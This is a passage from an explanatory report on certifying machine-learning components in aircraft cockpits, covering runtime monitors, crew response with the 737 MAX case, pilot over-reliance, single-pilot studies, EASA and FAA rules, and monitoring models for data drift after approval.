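A stricter monitor could catch more failures, but false alarms also create risk. Suppose the monitor wrongly rejects one good approach in 100, and each rejection leads to a go-around. That adds ten go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, compared with Munich's normal rate of 2.85. If one approach in 1,000 were dangerous, about ten out of every 11 alarms would be false. If one sudden handover in a million ended in an accident, the false alarms alone would cause 10⁻⁸ accidents per approach, five times the whole allowance. To stay within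 the allowance, the monitor could wrongly reject at most one good approach in 500, even if nothing else caused accidents.

For some functions, the monitor can't just switch off the AI component. Paul and colleagues rate both a wrong output from their runway alignment system and the loss of the system as catastrophic. A monitor that only disconnected the steering would replace one catastrophic failure condition with another, so the fallback must be able to keep the aircraft on the runway.

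## Can pilots be counted on to catch the AI's errors?

The crew is the last safeguard in most cockpit designs when a monitor disconnects an AI component or fails to detect that its output is wrong. Engineers can rate a failure as less severe if they expect a trained pilot to correct it, and the lower rating permits a simpler design. They call this taking credit for crew action. The credit is justified only if pilots respond as expected. Pilots did not respond as expected in two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people.

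### How an assessment takes credit for the crew

For a safety assessment to take credit for the crew's response to a failure, the crew must notice the failure, understand it and correct it in the time available. US rules cover parts of this, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Alerts must help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do, and they must be easy to detect and understand even when several occur at once. Pilots must be able to make the initial response to a control system failure without exceptional skill or strength. An FAA flight-test guide lets manufacturers assume that a pilot will take "immediate action" to reduce abnormal forces on the controls.

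The time condition is a simple sum:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) + t(aircraft responds) ≤ t(available)

Even with enough time, a crew can fail to notice an error, understand it or correct it. If the crew succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it catches 0.95³, or 86%, of errors. Suppose a camera system dangerously misplaces the runway on one approach in 1,000. The crew would reduce that to about 1.4 in 10,000, but if flights last two hours, a catastrophic condition is allowed on only two approaches in a billion. Even a crew that caught 999 out of 1,000 errors would leave 500 times the allowed number. Pilots can therefore make a fairly reliable system safer, but they can't make an ordinary neural network meet the limit for catastrophic conditions.

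Whether the crew has enough time to catch an error depends heavily on the situation. Suppose the camera system draws its box 30 metres left of the runway in fog. The crew first sees the real runway lights at 200 feet, and the aircraft has to be climbing away by 50 feet. At 135 knots on a three-degree approach, the descent from 200 to 50 feet takes 12.6 seconds. Now suppose a decision assistant in cruise recommends an airport whose only runway has closed. The crew has 20 minutes to change course before using its fuel reserve. The times for the individual steps are invented.

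| Step | Wrong runway position on final approach | Wrong airport in cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 4 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Understand it | 3 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Decide and act | 2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Aircraft responds | 3 seconds | 1 minute |
| Total | 12 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Time available | 12.6 seconds | 20 minutes |

If an unrelated alert distracts the crew for three seconds, the approach fails, but the diversion is unaffected. The crew in cruise can also call the airline's operations centre, where someone may know that the runway is closed.

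### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the function that failed on the 737 MAX, was conventional software with no machine learning. Boeing added it because the plane's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. If a sensor measured too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

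Boeing rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, trim immediately to relieve the forces and follow memorised procedures. According to the news site Malaysiakini, Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had assumed in its assessment that pilots would respond within three seconds of a malfunction.

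Boeing tested its rating with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose drop. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor as the cause. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to interpret several problems at once, which the simulator test had not required.

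The NTSB's account covers three flights, because a different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two angle sensors | About 20° | About 20° | 59° |
| Length of the first nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
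| Crew's response | Countered several movements, then switched off the electric trim | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not fully at the end | Partly countered the first movement, then apparently switched off the electric trim and later restored it |
| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed, 189 deaths | Crashed, 157 deaths |

The Ethiopian captain began to trim against the first movement about 12 seconds after it started. On Lion Air 610, the crew trimmed only after the ten-second movement had ended. Both crews may have pulled on the control column sooner, but Boeing had also expected them to trim immediately. Even the crew that landed safely switched the electric trim back on once and had to switch it off again when the problem returned.

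The assumption about pilots influenced the rest of the design. A catastrophic rating would have lowered the permitted probability from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. It would also have ruled out a design in which one failed sensor could cause the condition. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators criticised MCAS for relying too much on a single sensor. AirInsight quotes their conclusion that the "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. When Boeing changed MCAS in 2016 to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed, it had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and kept the rating.

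The investigators told the victims' families that Boeing's assumptions about pilot response were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). They added that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for the crews to respond. Pilot response was only part of the explanation, since the final report listed nine contributing factors, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

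The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. The FAA's guidance had allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about how pilots would respond, but gave no clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts, as AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) explains. The NTSB asked for better ways to check these assumptions. It also asked for designs, procedures or training that limit the harm when pilots respond differently than manufacturers assumed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). The second request is as important as the first because some pilots will always be slower than the average in any test.

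An AI component makes this kind of test harder to design. Boeing could have simulated a faulty angle-of-attack sensor because engineers know how such sensors fail. They know much less about which images will make a neural network misplace a runway. A crew following a misplaced runway box may also get no warning, whereas the 737 MAX crews had too many signals to interpret. A simulator test should therefore present plausible wrong outputs with the same alerts, if any, that the crew would get in flight.

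### What pilots do with a digital assistant

SafeTeam has tested its unstable-approach tool with pilots. An approach is unstable if, below 1,000 feet, the aircraft is outside set limits for speed, flight path or configuration, and the crew should normally go around. If the tool predicts an unstable approach, it shows "Stabilize" on the main flight display about four nautical miles from the runway. *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which five pilots from three airlines flew 24 simulated approaches to Munich, some with the tool's display and some without.

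| | Tool predicted an unstable approach | Tool predicted a stable approach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Stable | 1 | 15 | 16 |

The tool detected one of the eight unstable approaches, and half of its warnings were false. Of the 22 approaches without a warning, 7 (32%) were unstable, compared with 33% of all approaches, so pilots could learn almost nothing from the absence of a warning.

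Yet the pilots felt better informed with the tool. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated their awareness of the situation at 9.56 with it and 8.19 without it, a statistically significant difference. Since the tool gave only two warnings during the experiment, most of the improvement must have come from approaches on which it displayed nothing. Beller and colleagues treat the higher ratings as a benefit, but the ratings could equally be an early sign of over-reliance, with pilots taking a blank display as reassurance. The experiment can't show which is right, because the pilots rated their own awareness and the analysis covered only four of them. They also rated their workload slightly higher with the tool, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

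Only one of the eight unstable approaches ended in a go-around. It was the one the tool had correctly identified, and the pilot said the warning had reinforced a decision already forming. Beller and colleagues say the results support the view that the tool benefits go-around decisions, but acknowledge that the numbers are too small for quantitative analysis.

In the interviews, one pilot said it took "three more seconds" to work out which value the warning referred to, because the display showed only "Stabilize". A false warning could lead a pilot to search for a problem that didn't exist while another value drifted out of limits. A late warning could also encourage a crew to try to rescue an approach it should abandon.

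The pilots therefore wanted the tool to show which value needed correcting, and to do so earlier. At Munich, an aircraft four miles out at 170 knots reaches 1,000 feet about 20 seconds later, which leaves little time to slow down. A warning at six miles would leave about a minute. But controllers often ask crews to keep 170 knots until four miles, so a crew warned earlier might not be allowed to slow down. Some pilots also worried that more explanation would clutter the display.

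DLR used its assistant AIR-DA in a test with 21 commercial pilots to find out how much information about the AI they need before they trust it. In another experiment (DLR, 2025), 19 commercial pilots used a display showing which tasks are pending and whether the human or the assistance system should do them. DLR's announcements describe the tests but give no error rates or response times.

To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to give pilots a wrong cue without warning them, count how many follow it and time how long the others take to correct it. Trust ratings alone would not suffice. By the 3/n rule, researchers would need 300 independent trials without a miss to support the claim that pilots catch 99% of wrong cues. Repeating the test with the same few pilots would not be enough, because anyone who has received one wrong cue will look for the next.

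Showing the AI's uncertainty might help pilots decide when to check its output. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports that participants at a 2026 industry forum wanted AI tools to show when their confidence is low or answer "I don't know". They were mostly discussing tools for safety departments, whose staff have time to investigate. In a cockpit, such a display could mislead the pilot when the AI is wrong but its confidence is high, because it would give the pilot another reason to believe the output.

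Pilots also need to keep the skills they would use to take over from the AI. In a survey by EASA (2025), aviation professionals worried that human abilities would decline if AI took over tasks. They rated their acceptance of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of eight hypothetical applications. The survey collected opinions and did not measure skill, but the concern about declining skills is reasonable for a task that pilots rarely practise and must perform within seconds.

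It is therefore misleading to treat the pilot as a fixed barrier. A bow-tie diagram, a common tool in aviation, puts a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and barriers between them. SafeTeam's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) describes a two-day workshop in which project members tried the method on AI tools and judged it unsuitable for higher levels of automation. They found it could not adequately represent how people and machines influence each other. For example, pilots may check a more reliable tool less often, so improving one barrier can weaken the next. SafeTeam suggests alternatives such as STPA, which looks for control actions that become unsafe in certain situations, including those that arise between a pilot and a machine.

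### When the second pilot is asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed flying the cruise part of long flights with one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO. A more distant proposal, single-pilot operations, would have one pilot fly from take-off to landing. Either change would remove a check that exists on every airliner today, and the manufacturers would have to replace it with technology.

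EASA commissioned a study of both ideas, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that eMCO could not currently be shown to be as safe as normal operations. The researchers used interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. According to EASA, one experiment took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024.

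The proposal extends the rest that pilots already take in cruise. European guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. In the version Rutten and colleagues tested, the other pilot was alone for 150 minutes. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during this period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

The sleeping pilot is also slow to take over. Earlier research suggests that people can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking, and most pilots in one of the experiments found it hard to wait out a fixed recovery period before helping with an abnormal situation. In some emergencies, even a pilot who woke quickly would be too late. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake up, recognise the danger and put on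 an oxygen mask.

One pilot in the experiments chose the wrong diversion airport during a simulated medical emergency. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they went through the FORDEC decision steps together. A digital assistant might have caught this mistake, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could replace cross-checking for all tasks and decisions.

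Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without a preceding eMCO period. But the researchers had already woken the resting pilot for another reason, and both pilots were in the cockpit when the fire started, so the test did not show how one pilot would cope alone while the other slept.

Noticing that a colleague is ill may be the hardest function to replace. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect subtle incapacitation, and 90 seconds on average. Human colleagues are therefore not especially fast, but they notice pale skin or illogical actions and can ask questions. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Eye-tracking cameras may struggle with sunglasses or changing light, and a system that monitors for unusual control inputs has little to observe in cruise,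 when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods.

They put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at about 10⁻⁶, without stating the unit. If the figure is per flight hour, and authorities applied the usual target for catastrophic conditions, the backup, including the detection system, the autopilot and the sleeping pilot's return, could fail in no more than one case in 1,000. Showing such reliability would take 3,000 realistic trials without a failure.

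"Cannot be demonstrated" is a weaker finding than "unsafe". Manufacturers told Rutten and colleagues that their aircraft would monitor the pilot but gave no details of the equipment, so the researchers could not judge how well it would work. Some obstacles would remain even with excellent equipment, such as the need for toilet breaks, which healthy pilots take on average a little more than every two hours.

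EASA responded by focusing its rulemaking on new flight-deck technology for two-pilot crews. It says a future "smart cockpit" might allow new operating concepts, but only after the cockpit's systems have proved their safety benefit in two-pilot operations. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports the same conclusion, that more research and new technology are needed first. Airbus was expected to continue its own research, according to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025).

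Pilots' associations welcomed the result. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, considered the idea stalled for now. In a statement included in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots said the study validated their concerns but was "not a final verdict". In an earlier position paper, the association cited the 737 MAX as evidence that commercial pressure can lead to fatal design and certification decisions, and warned that regulators could come to serve manufacturers' interests.

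The study is more useful than statements from pilots, who have jobs at stake, or manufacturers, who have aircraft to sell, because it identifies specific problems that better equipment and further tests could address. Rutten and colleagues also expect no economic benefit from eMCO unless regulators change the limits on pilots' duty hours.

### Where automation covers for the crew

Human crews also make mistakes. A Flight Safety Foundation task force, cited by Beller and colleagues, studied 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997 and found that an unstable approach helped cause 66% of them. In the SafeTeam simulator, pilots continued seven of their eight unstable approaches. A tool that reliably prevented even some of these could improve safety, even if it also made mistakes.

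Some automatic functions are attractive because they act when people are slow or unable to. Rutten and colleagues assume that aircraft approved for eMCO would fly collision-avoidance manoeuvres automatically and start an emergency descent when the cabin loses pressure. Both functions respond to conditions that conventional equipment can measure, and the correct response is largely known in advance. Choosing a diversion airport requires more judgement, so it is harder to automate and to check.

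There is less evidence for AI that takes over broader duties. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that the DARWIN trials included simulated emergencies, but a few flights can't establish how often the system would fail.

A backup for an incapacitated pilot doesn't need to be as reliable as a system used on every flight. Suppose a pilot flying alone becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and an automatic landing system fails once in 100 uses. Both would happen together once in 100 million hours. Without the system, every incapacitation could end in a crash. But if an airline used the same system for every landing, it would fail once in 100 flights. A healthy second pilot is the better backup in most situations, but the automatic system could help if both pilots became ill.

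The main danger of a pilot incapacitation monitor may be that it takes control from a healthy pilot. If the monitor wrongly declared a pilot incapacitated once in 10,000 hours, there would be 100 false takeovers for each real case. The pilot therefore needs a simple way to cancel a takeover, but one that an unconscious pilot slumped over the controls can't trigger by accident.

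## What must be shown to regulators, before approval and in service?

As of December 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has a finished set of rules for approving AI components in the cockpit. The ordinary rules for aircraft systems apply in full, and the manufacturer must agree with the authority on what extra evidence to provide for the machine-learned part. Europe has published draft rules, but they exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems with full authority. The FAA intends to gain experience on individual projects first and then derive general guidance from them.

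### Special conditions in Europe

An authority can add a special condition to a project when a design has a new feature that existing rules don't cover. EASA wrote one for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after manufacturers proposed to build neural networks into systems that were going through certification. Its central requirement is that the applicant must show compliance with each applicable objective in EASA's first guidance on Level 1 machine learning, and plan the development accordingly.

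The guidance is not law, but a special condition makes it binding for a particular project. EASA can therefore approve a product before the general rules are ready. But the guidance keeps changing, so applicants with similar products may have to meet different editions of it. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency was also updating special conditions for large aeroplanes.

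### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first draft rules for AI in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Anyone can comment on an NPA before EASA adopts it. EASA wrote this one in response to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI in general and directs the agency to carry them over into aviation.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website for drone pilots, summarises the scope.

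| | Covered | Excluded for now |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 |
| Type of AI | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Hybrid AI with a high safety impact |
| Learning | Before the system enters service | During operation |
| Worst failure | Less than catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| AI tools for verification | Those whose results a person checks independently | Those without such a check |

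The GE runway alignment system would fall outside this scope because its failures can be catastrophic, while a traffic camera that only puts a marker on a display could fall within it. If the summary is accurate, the draft covers more than EASA's 2024 guidance, which initially excluded hazardous functions as well as catastrophic ones. Which systems are in scope depends largely on whether EASA applies the limit to the whole function or only to the AI component. A conventional monitor can lower the assurance level that the component needs, but it can't make the failure of the function less severe.

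EASA explained two of its limits in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It restricts criticality at first so that developers can innovate within manageable boundaries. It also bars safety-related systems from learning during operation. Without this rule, each aircraft in a fleet could end up with a different network, and test results for one would no longer apply to the others. Developers may still retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

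### The evidence an applicant has to supply

Under the draft, an applicant starts with a risk assessment. 120magl describes five hazard classes, from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no impact), and assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. In the article's example, an automatic taxi system in class H3 needs AL3, which involves rigorous testing and a fallback. The applicant also has to show that people can understand the system's outputs and intervene.

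Much of the remaining evidence concerns data. Developers must define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them, trace where the data came from and keep the training and test sets independent. EASA has also proposed a test for AI tools that help with this work. For example, a tool that labels the runway's corners in training images may need no approval of its own if engineers independently verify every label. If they rely on unverified labels in a safety-related activity, they should first qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

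Developers must also show that their evidence has no dangerous gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA's 2024 guidance suggests dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small boxes, called hypercubes, then checking how much data each one contains and how stable the model is there.

The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of conditions. If the ODD of a camera landing system has eight conditions, such as distance, height, sun angle and visibility, and the developers divide each into ten ranges, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, boxes. Even if each of the 179,327 training images in the GE study fell into a different box, more than 99.8% of the boxes would be empty. Developers can leave out combinations that can't occur, such as sun glare with the sun below the horizon. They still need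 a good argument for treating neighbouring boxes as similar, and one image is weak evidence about the rest of its box.

Pilots object to the draft for a different reason. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. That position conflicts with Level 2, where a system can act by itself while the pilot supervises. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how they reach their results.

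EASA's reply, in effect, is that the pilot can override a Level 2 system and must get enough explanation to do so safely. This answers the concern about authority better than the concern about understanding. A display can briefly explain why the system recommends a turn, but nobody can yet explain a large image network completely enough to predict its next mistake. If regulators applied the association's demand literally, most camera systems would fail, including those that only advise.

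### The second proposal

NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and EASA still has to connect it to the rules for aircraft design, flight operations and other fields. EASA intends to amend regulations including those on aircrew, air traffic management, aerodromes and information security, along with all related certification specifications. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026.

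EASA's public list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, did not include the second proposal at the end of May 2026. The proposal had still not been published by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses. There is no sign that the second proposal has appeared since. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the current phase of the agency's programme running until 2027, so a delay into next year would still fit the broader plan.

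### What Proposed Issue 3 adds

EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. Unlike the draft rules, the paper covers Level 3 AI. It also covers more types of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge.

Level 3 raises a legal problem because the AI Act requires effective human oversight. mefby describes two solutions that EASA proposes. With remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring instead of a person.

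Delegated oversight closely resembles a runtime monitor and has the same main weakness, which is that it must recognise dangerous outputs that look normal. A human supervisor can also respond to a situation that nobody wrote a limit for, and the delegated system replaces this ability only if its designers have foreseen the situation. This difference remains even if, as a supporter could argue, humans still decide what the aircraft may do because people wrote the monitor's limits in advance.

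Another idea in the paper is net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally considered only the harm a system could do when it fails. EASA now proposes that a system could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, for example DAL D instead of DAL C, if it makes operations safer overall. A special EASA board would decide, a minimum level would apply, and there would be no reduction for the most severe failure conditions.

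The case for accepting a lower assurance level is strongest for tools like the traffic camera. If the camera reveals most of the aircraft that a pilot would otherwise miss, a certification process that keeps it out of small aeroplanes also leads to deaths. But developers must first prove that the camera helps more than it distracts. That requires reliable tests, and a lower assurance level makes those tests less rigorous. EASA could reasonably insist on full evidence of the benefit before it relaxes anything else.

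Applicants could gather some of that evidence in shadow operations, where the system runs without influencing the flight. None of this is binding, and an applicant with a Level 3 system can use the paper only as a preview of what EASA may ask for.

### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA's July 2024 AI roadmap is based on seven principles. The agency wants to keep existing aviation rules wherever they work, focus on safety, treat AI as a tool, distinguish AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in use, proceed in small steps, begin with low-risk uses and adopt industry standards.

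A company brings a project to the FAA early, and the two sides record the open questions and their solutions in an issue paper. The results can become special conditions for that product. Once several projects have led to similar answers, the FAA can turn them into policy for a type of use, and eventually into general guidance. The FAA wants to study three types of use: networks that replace slow calculations, networks that recognise features in an image, and networks that perceive the surroundings.

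This approach suits a technology when nobody knows in advance what evidence to require. An applicant with a small network that recommends altitudes doesn't have to wait until experts agree on how to test cameras. But the FAA concedes that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market. A manufacturer must pay for data and tests before it knows whether the FAA will accept them, and its competitors may learn little from the outcome if the issue papers stay private.

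The roadmap also listed the policy that was to follow.

| Planned document | Purpose | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Tells applicants to disclose AI early and discuss a path to certification | Draft in late 2024 |
| Policy memo | Lists points to settle in an issue paper | Draft in late 2024 |
| Certification position papers | Set out stable policy for particular uses | Early 2026 |
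| Advisory circulars | Give general guidance, coordinated with other authorities | None |

It is unclear whether the FAA has issued any of them in final form. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance. The roadmap estimated that common methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. For AI that keeps learning in service, it expected more than three years of basic research.

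The two authorities also differ in how they describe AI. EASA uses the terms "human-AI teaming" and "collaboration", and describes a Level 2B system as sharing a goal with the pilot. The FAA avoids such language because a pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a human would. It also says AI can't be a copilot or be accountable for anything. A company seeking approval from both can build the same product, but it should be careful with the word "teammate" in its American documents and training material.

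### The joint standard

Both authorities are relying on ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE International, to provide the engineering detail. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as a draft in late October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December. Reports on human factors and information security have the same target date. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due by the end of June 2027, so the first users of the standard may have to work without them.

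The standard is meant to cover the part of development that DO-178C can't handle. The FAA divides the work into two stages. Engineers first produce a model, which is a mathematical function, and then implement it in software and hardware by conventional methods. EASA draws the same division as a W, two V-shaped processes side by side. For a camera that finds the runway, the work runs roughly as follows:

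1. The engineers write requirements for the AI component and define its ODD.
2. They collect and label images, check that these cover the ODD, and set aside some for testing.
3. They train the network, freeze it and test it on the images they set aside. This completes the first V.
4. They convert the frozen network into software for the aircraft's computer.
5. They test the converted network on that computer and check the results against the original requirements. This completes the second V.

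Step 5 is necessary because the conversion can change the network. An aircraft computer may store each weight with fewer digits than the training computer did, and the small rounding errors can add up over many layers. Conventional traceability is possible again in the second V, because engineers can trace each line of the aircraft's software to the frozen model.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites a study that applied the draft standard to the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Such trials can show whether engineers are able to follow the process, but an authority might not accept the result, particularly while the standard may still change.

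### How far approval has gone

Work on certification began with functions that can do little harm. In 2022, researchers published a study on certifying low-criticality learned systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites later work on a runway sign classifier designed to meet DAL C, and a 2025 proposal to automate part of the certification of low-criticality systems. These are research designs. The agreement between Collins Aerospace and the FAA on evidence for a DAL D altitude adviser went further, because it involved a regulator and a company with a product in mind.

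The most advanced public case at a higher level is Daedalean's visual traffic detection system, which has two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, the avionics maker Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval of PilotEye in December 2021, with EASA reviewing it at the same time. In May 2025, AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean had applied to EASA for approval of the helicopter version and that both versions are to meet DAL C.

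The expected approval date has slipped more than once. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025. In October 2025, AOPA, the aircraft owners and pilots association, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. Soudain then spoke of possible approval in early 2026. No announcement has been found since, so the product's approval is unconfirmed and DAL C remains its planned level.

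EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference also suggests that the agency has not yet approved an AI system for the flight deck. The paper lists EASA's recent work on AI without mentioning a certificate, and describes assistance to aircrew as an application that the industry is exploring. This is weak evidence because the paper is about policy, but EASA would probably have mentioned a first approval.

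In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected runway overrun alerts, which warn a crew that the aircraft may not stop in time, to be approved before traffic detection. It is also unclear whether they were approved.

Machine learning has already influenced collision avoidance systems, which are widely used in cockpits. The FAA says developers used it to create the risk models behind ACAS X. But ACAS X stores the result as a table that engineers can inspect entry by entry, so its approval is only a limited precedent for a neural network that processes camera images.

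Systems with more authority are much further from approval. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Levels 2 and 3A before 2035, and none for Level 3B until 2050. Forecasts that far ahead are unreliable and could be too early or too late. The traffic camera, for example, has already taken years longer than planned.

### Watching a model that doesn't change

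The inputs to a frozen network change after approval as airports install new lights, camera lenses age, and airlines open routes to places with different weather. Engineers call this data drift, and it can raise the error rate even though the software hasn't changed.

Under the European draft, organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. The FAA treats monitoring of learned AI as part of the continued operational safety programme that already covers the rest of the aircraft. The main difficulty is choosing an indicator that shows a problem early enough to act on it.

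Dangerous errors are usually too rare to show quickly that a system has become less safe. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year will average three dangerous errors a year if its system just meets the limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major failure condition. If the true rate doubles, the average will rise to six, but a fleet whose rate hasn't changed will also have six or more errors about one year in 12. The manufacturer could easily need several years to notice the difference.

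Events that happen more often give an earlier warning. The manufacturer can count how often the input filter rejects an image, the pilot overrides the system, or the camera disagrees with an instrument landing system where the runway has one. A rise in any of these shows something has changed. Engineers then have to find out whether the network's answers have got worse, because a filter may reject many unfamiliar images that the network would have handled well.

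Incident reports from crews are useful but incomplete, because pilots can't report that a traffic camera missed an aircraft if they never saw it either. When a crew does report an error, engineers may be unable to reproduce it without the images, the network's output, the state of the monitor and the version of the model.

Recording all of that takes a lot of storage. A camera with a million one-byte pixels, running at ten frames per second, produces 600 megabytes of uncompressed data in the last minute of an approach. If an airline kept only the approaches on which a monitor raised an alarm, it would have no record of the errors the monitor missed. Keeping a random sample of the other approaches as well would give engineers a chance to find those errors.

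Ownership of the data is also in question. The European Cockpit Association wants the data that pilots generate to be used only with their collective consent, with legal safeguards and a share of the commercial benefit. It also wants that use to stay within the scope of the system as originally certified. Pilots have good reason to fear that an airline could use recordings to punish them. But strictly limiting use to the original system could prevent a manufacturer from using a recorded error to train the next system, so the parties would need to agree on terms before the first aircraft enters service.

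### A worked example of an update

A hypothetical camera system helps the same fleet of 100 aircraft find the runway. With two-hour flights, the fleet makes 150,000 approaches a year. The system's dangerous errors count as a major failure condition, which is limited to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. Version 1 is below that limit, with an error rate of 10⁻⁵ per approach.

Then some airports replace their runway lights with brighter ones that were not in the training data. These airports account for 10% of approaches, and version 1 is dangerously wrong on one in 2,000 of them. The average rate becomes:

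0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × (5 × 10⁻⁴) = 5.9 × 10⁻⁵

This is about three times the limit. The first sign comes from the input filter, which normally rejects 1% of approaches but rejects 5% of those with the new lights. The fleet makes 1,250 such approaches in one month, so the filter stops the system about 62 times instead of 12 or 13. The manufacturer can see this increase long before it has enough dangerous errors to analyse.

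It first restricts the system to runways with the old lights. This requires no new software, but it works only if the airline knows which runways have changed and crews follow the restriction. Meanwhile, the engineers collect images of the new lights and train version 2. The table gives the true error rates, which the engineers would have to estimate.

| | Error rate with old lights | Error rate with new lights | Average rate | Dangerous errors a year |
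|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, before the change | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | No such approaches | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 |
| Version 1, unrestricted | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 |
| Version 1, old lights only | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Not used | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 |
| Version 2 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 |

Version 2 solves the problem with the new lights and meets the limit. But training changed all the weights, and the network is now wrong almost twice as often with the old lights. Compared with the restricted version 1, the update doubles the number of dangerous errors and makes the system available on another 15,000 approaches. If crews can fly those approaches safely by other means, the airline would be better off keeping the restriction until the engineers have a version that is no worse on the old lights.

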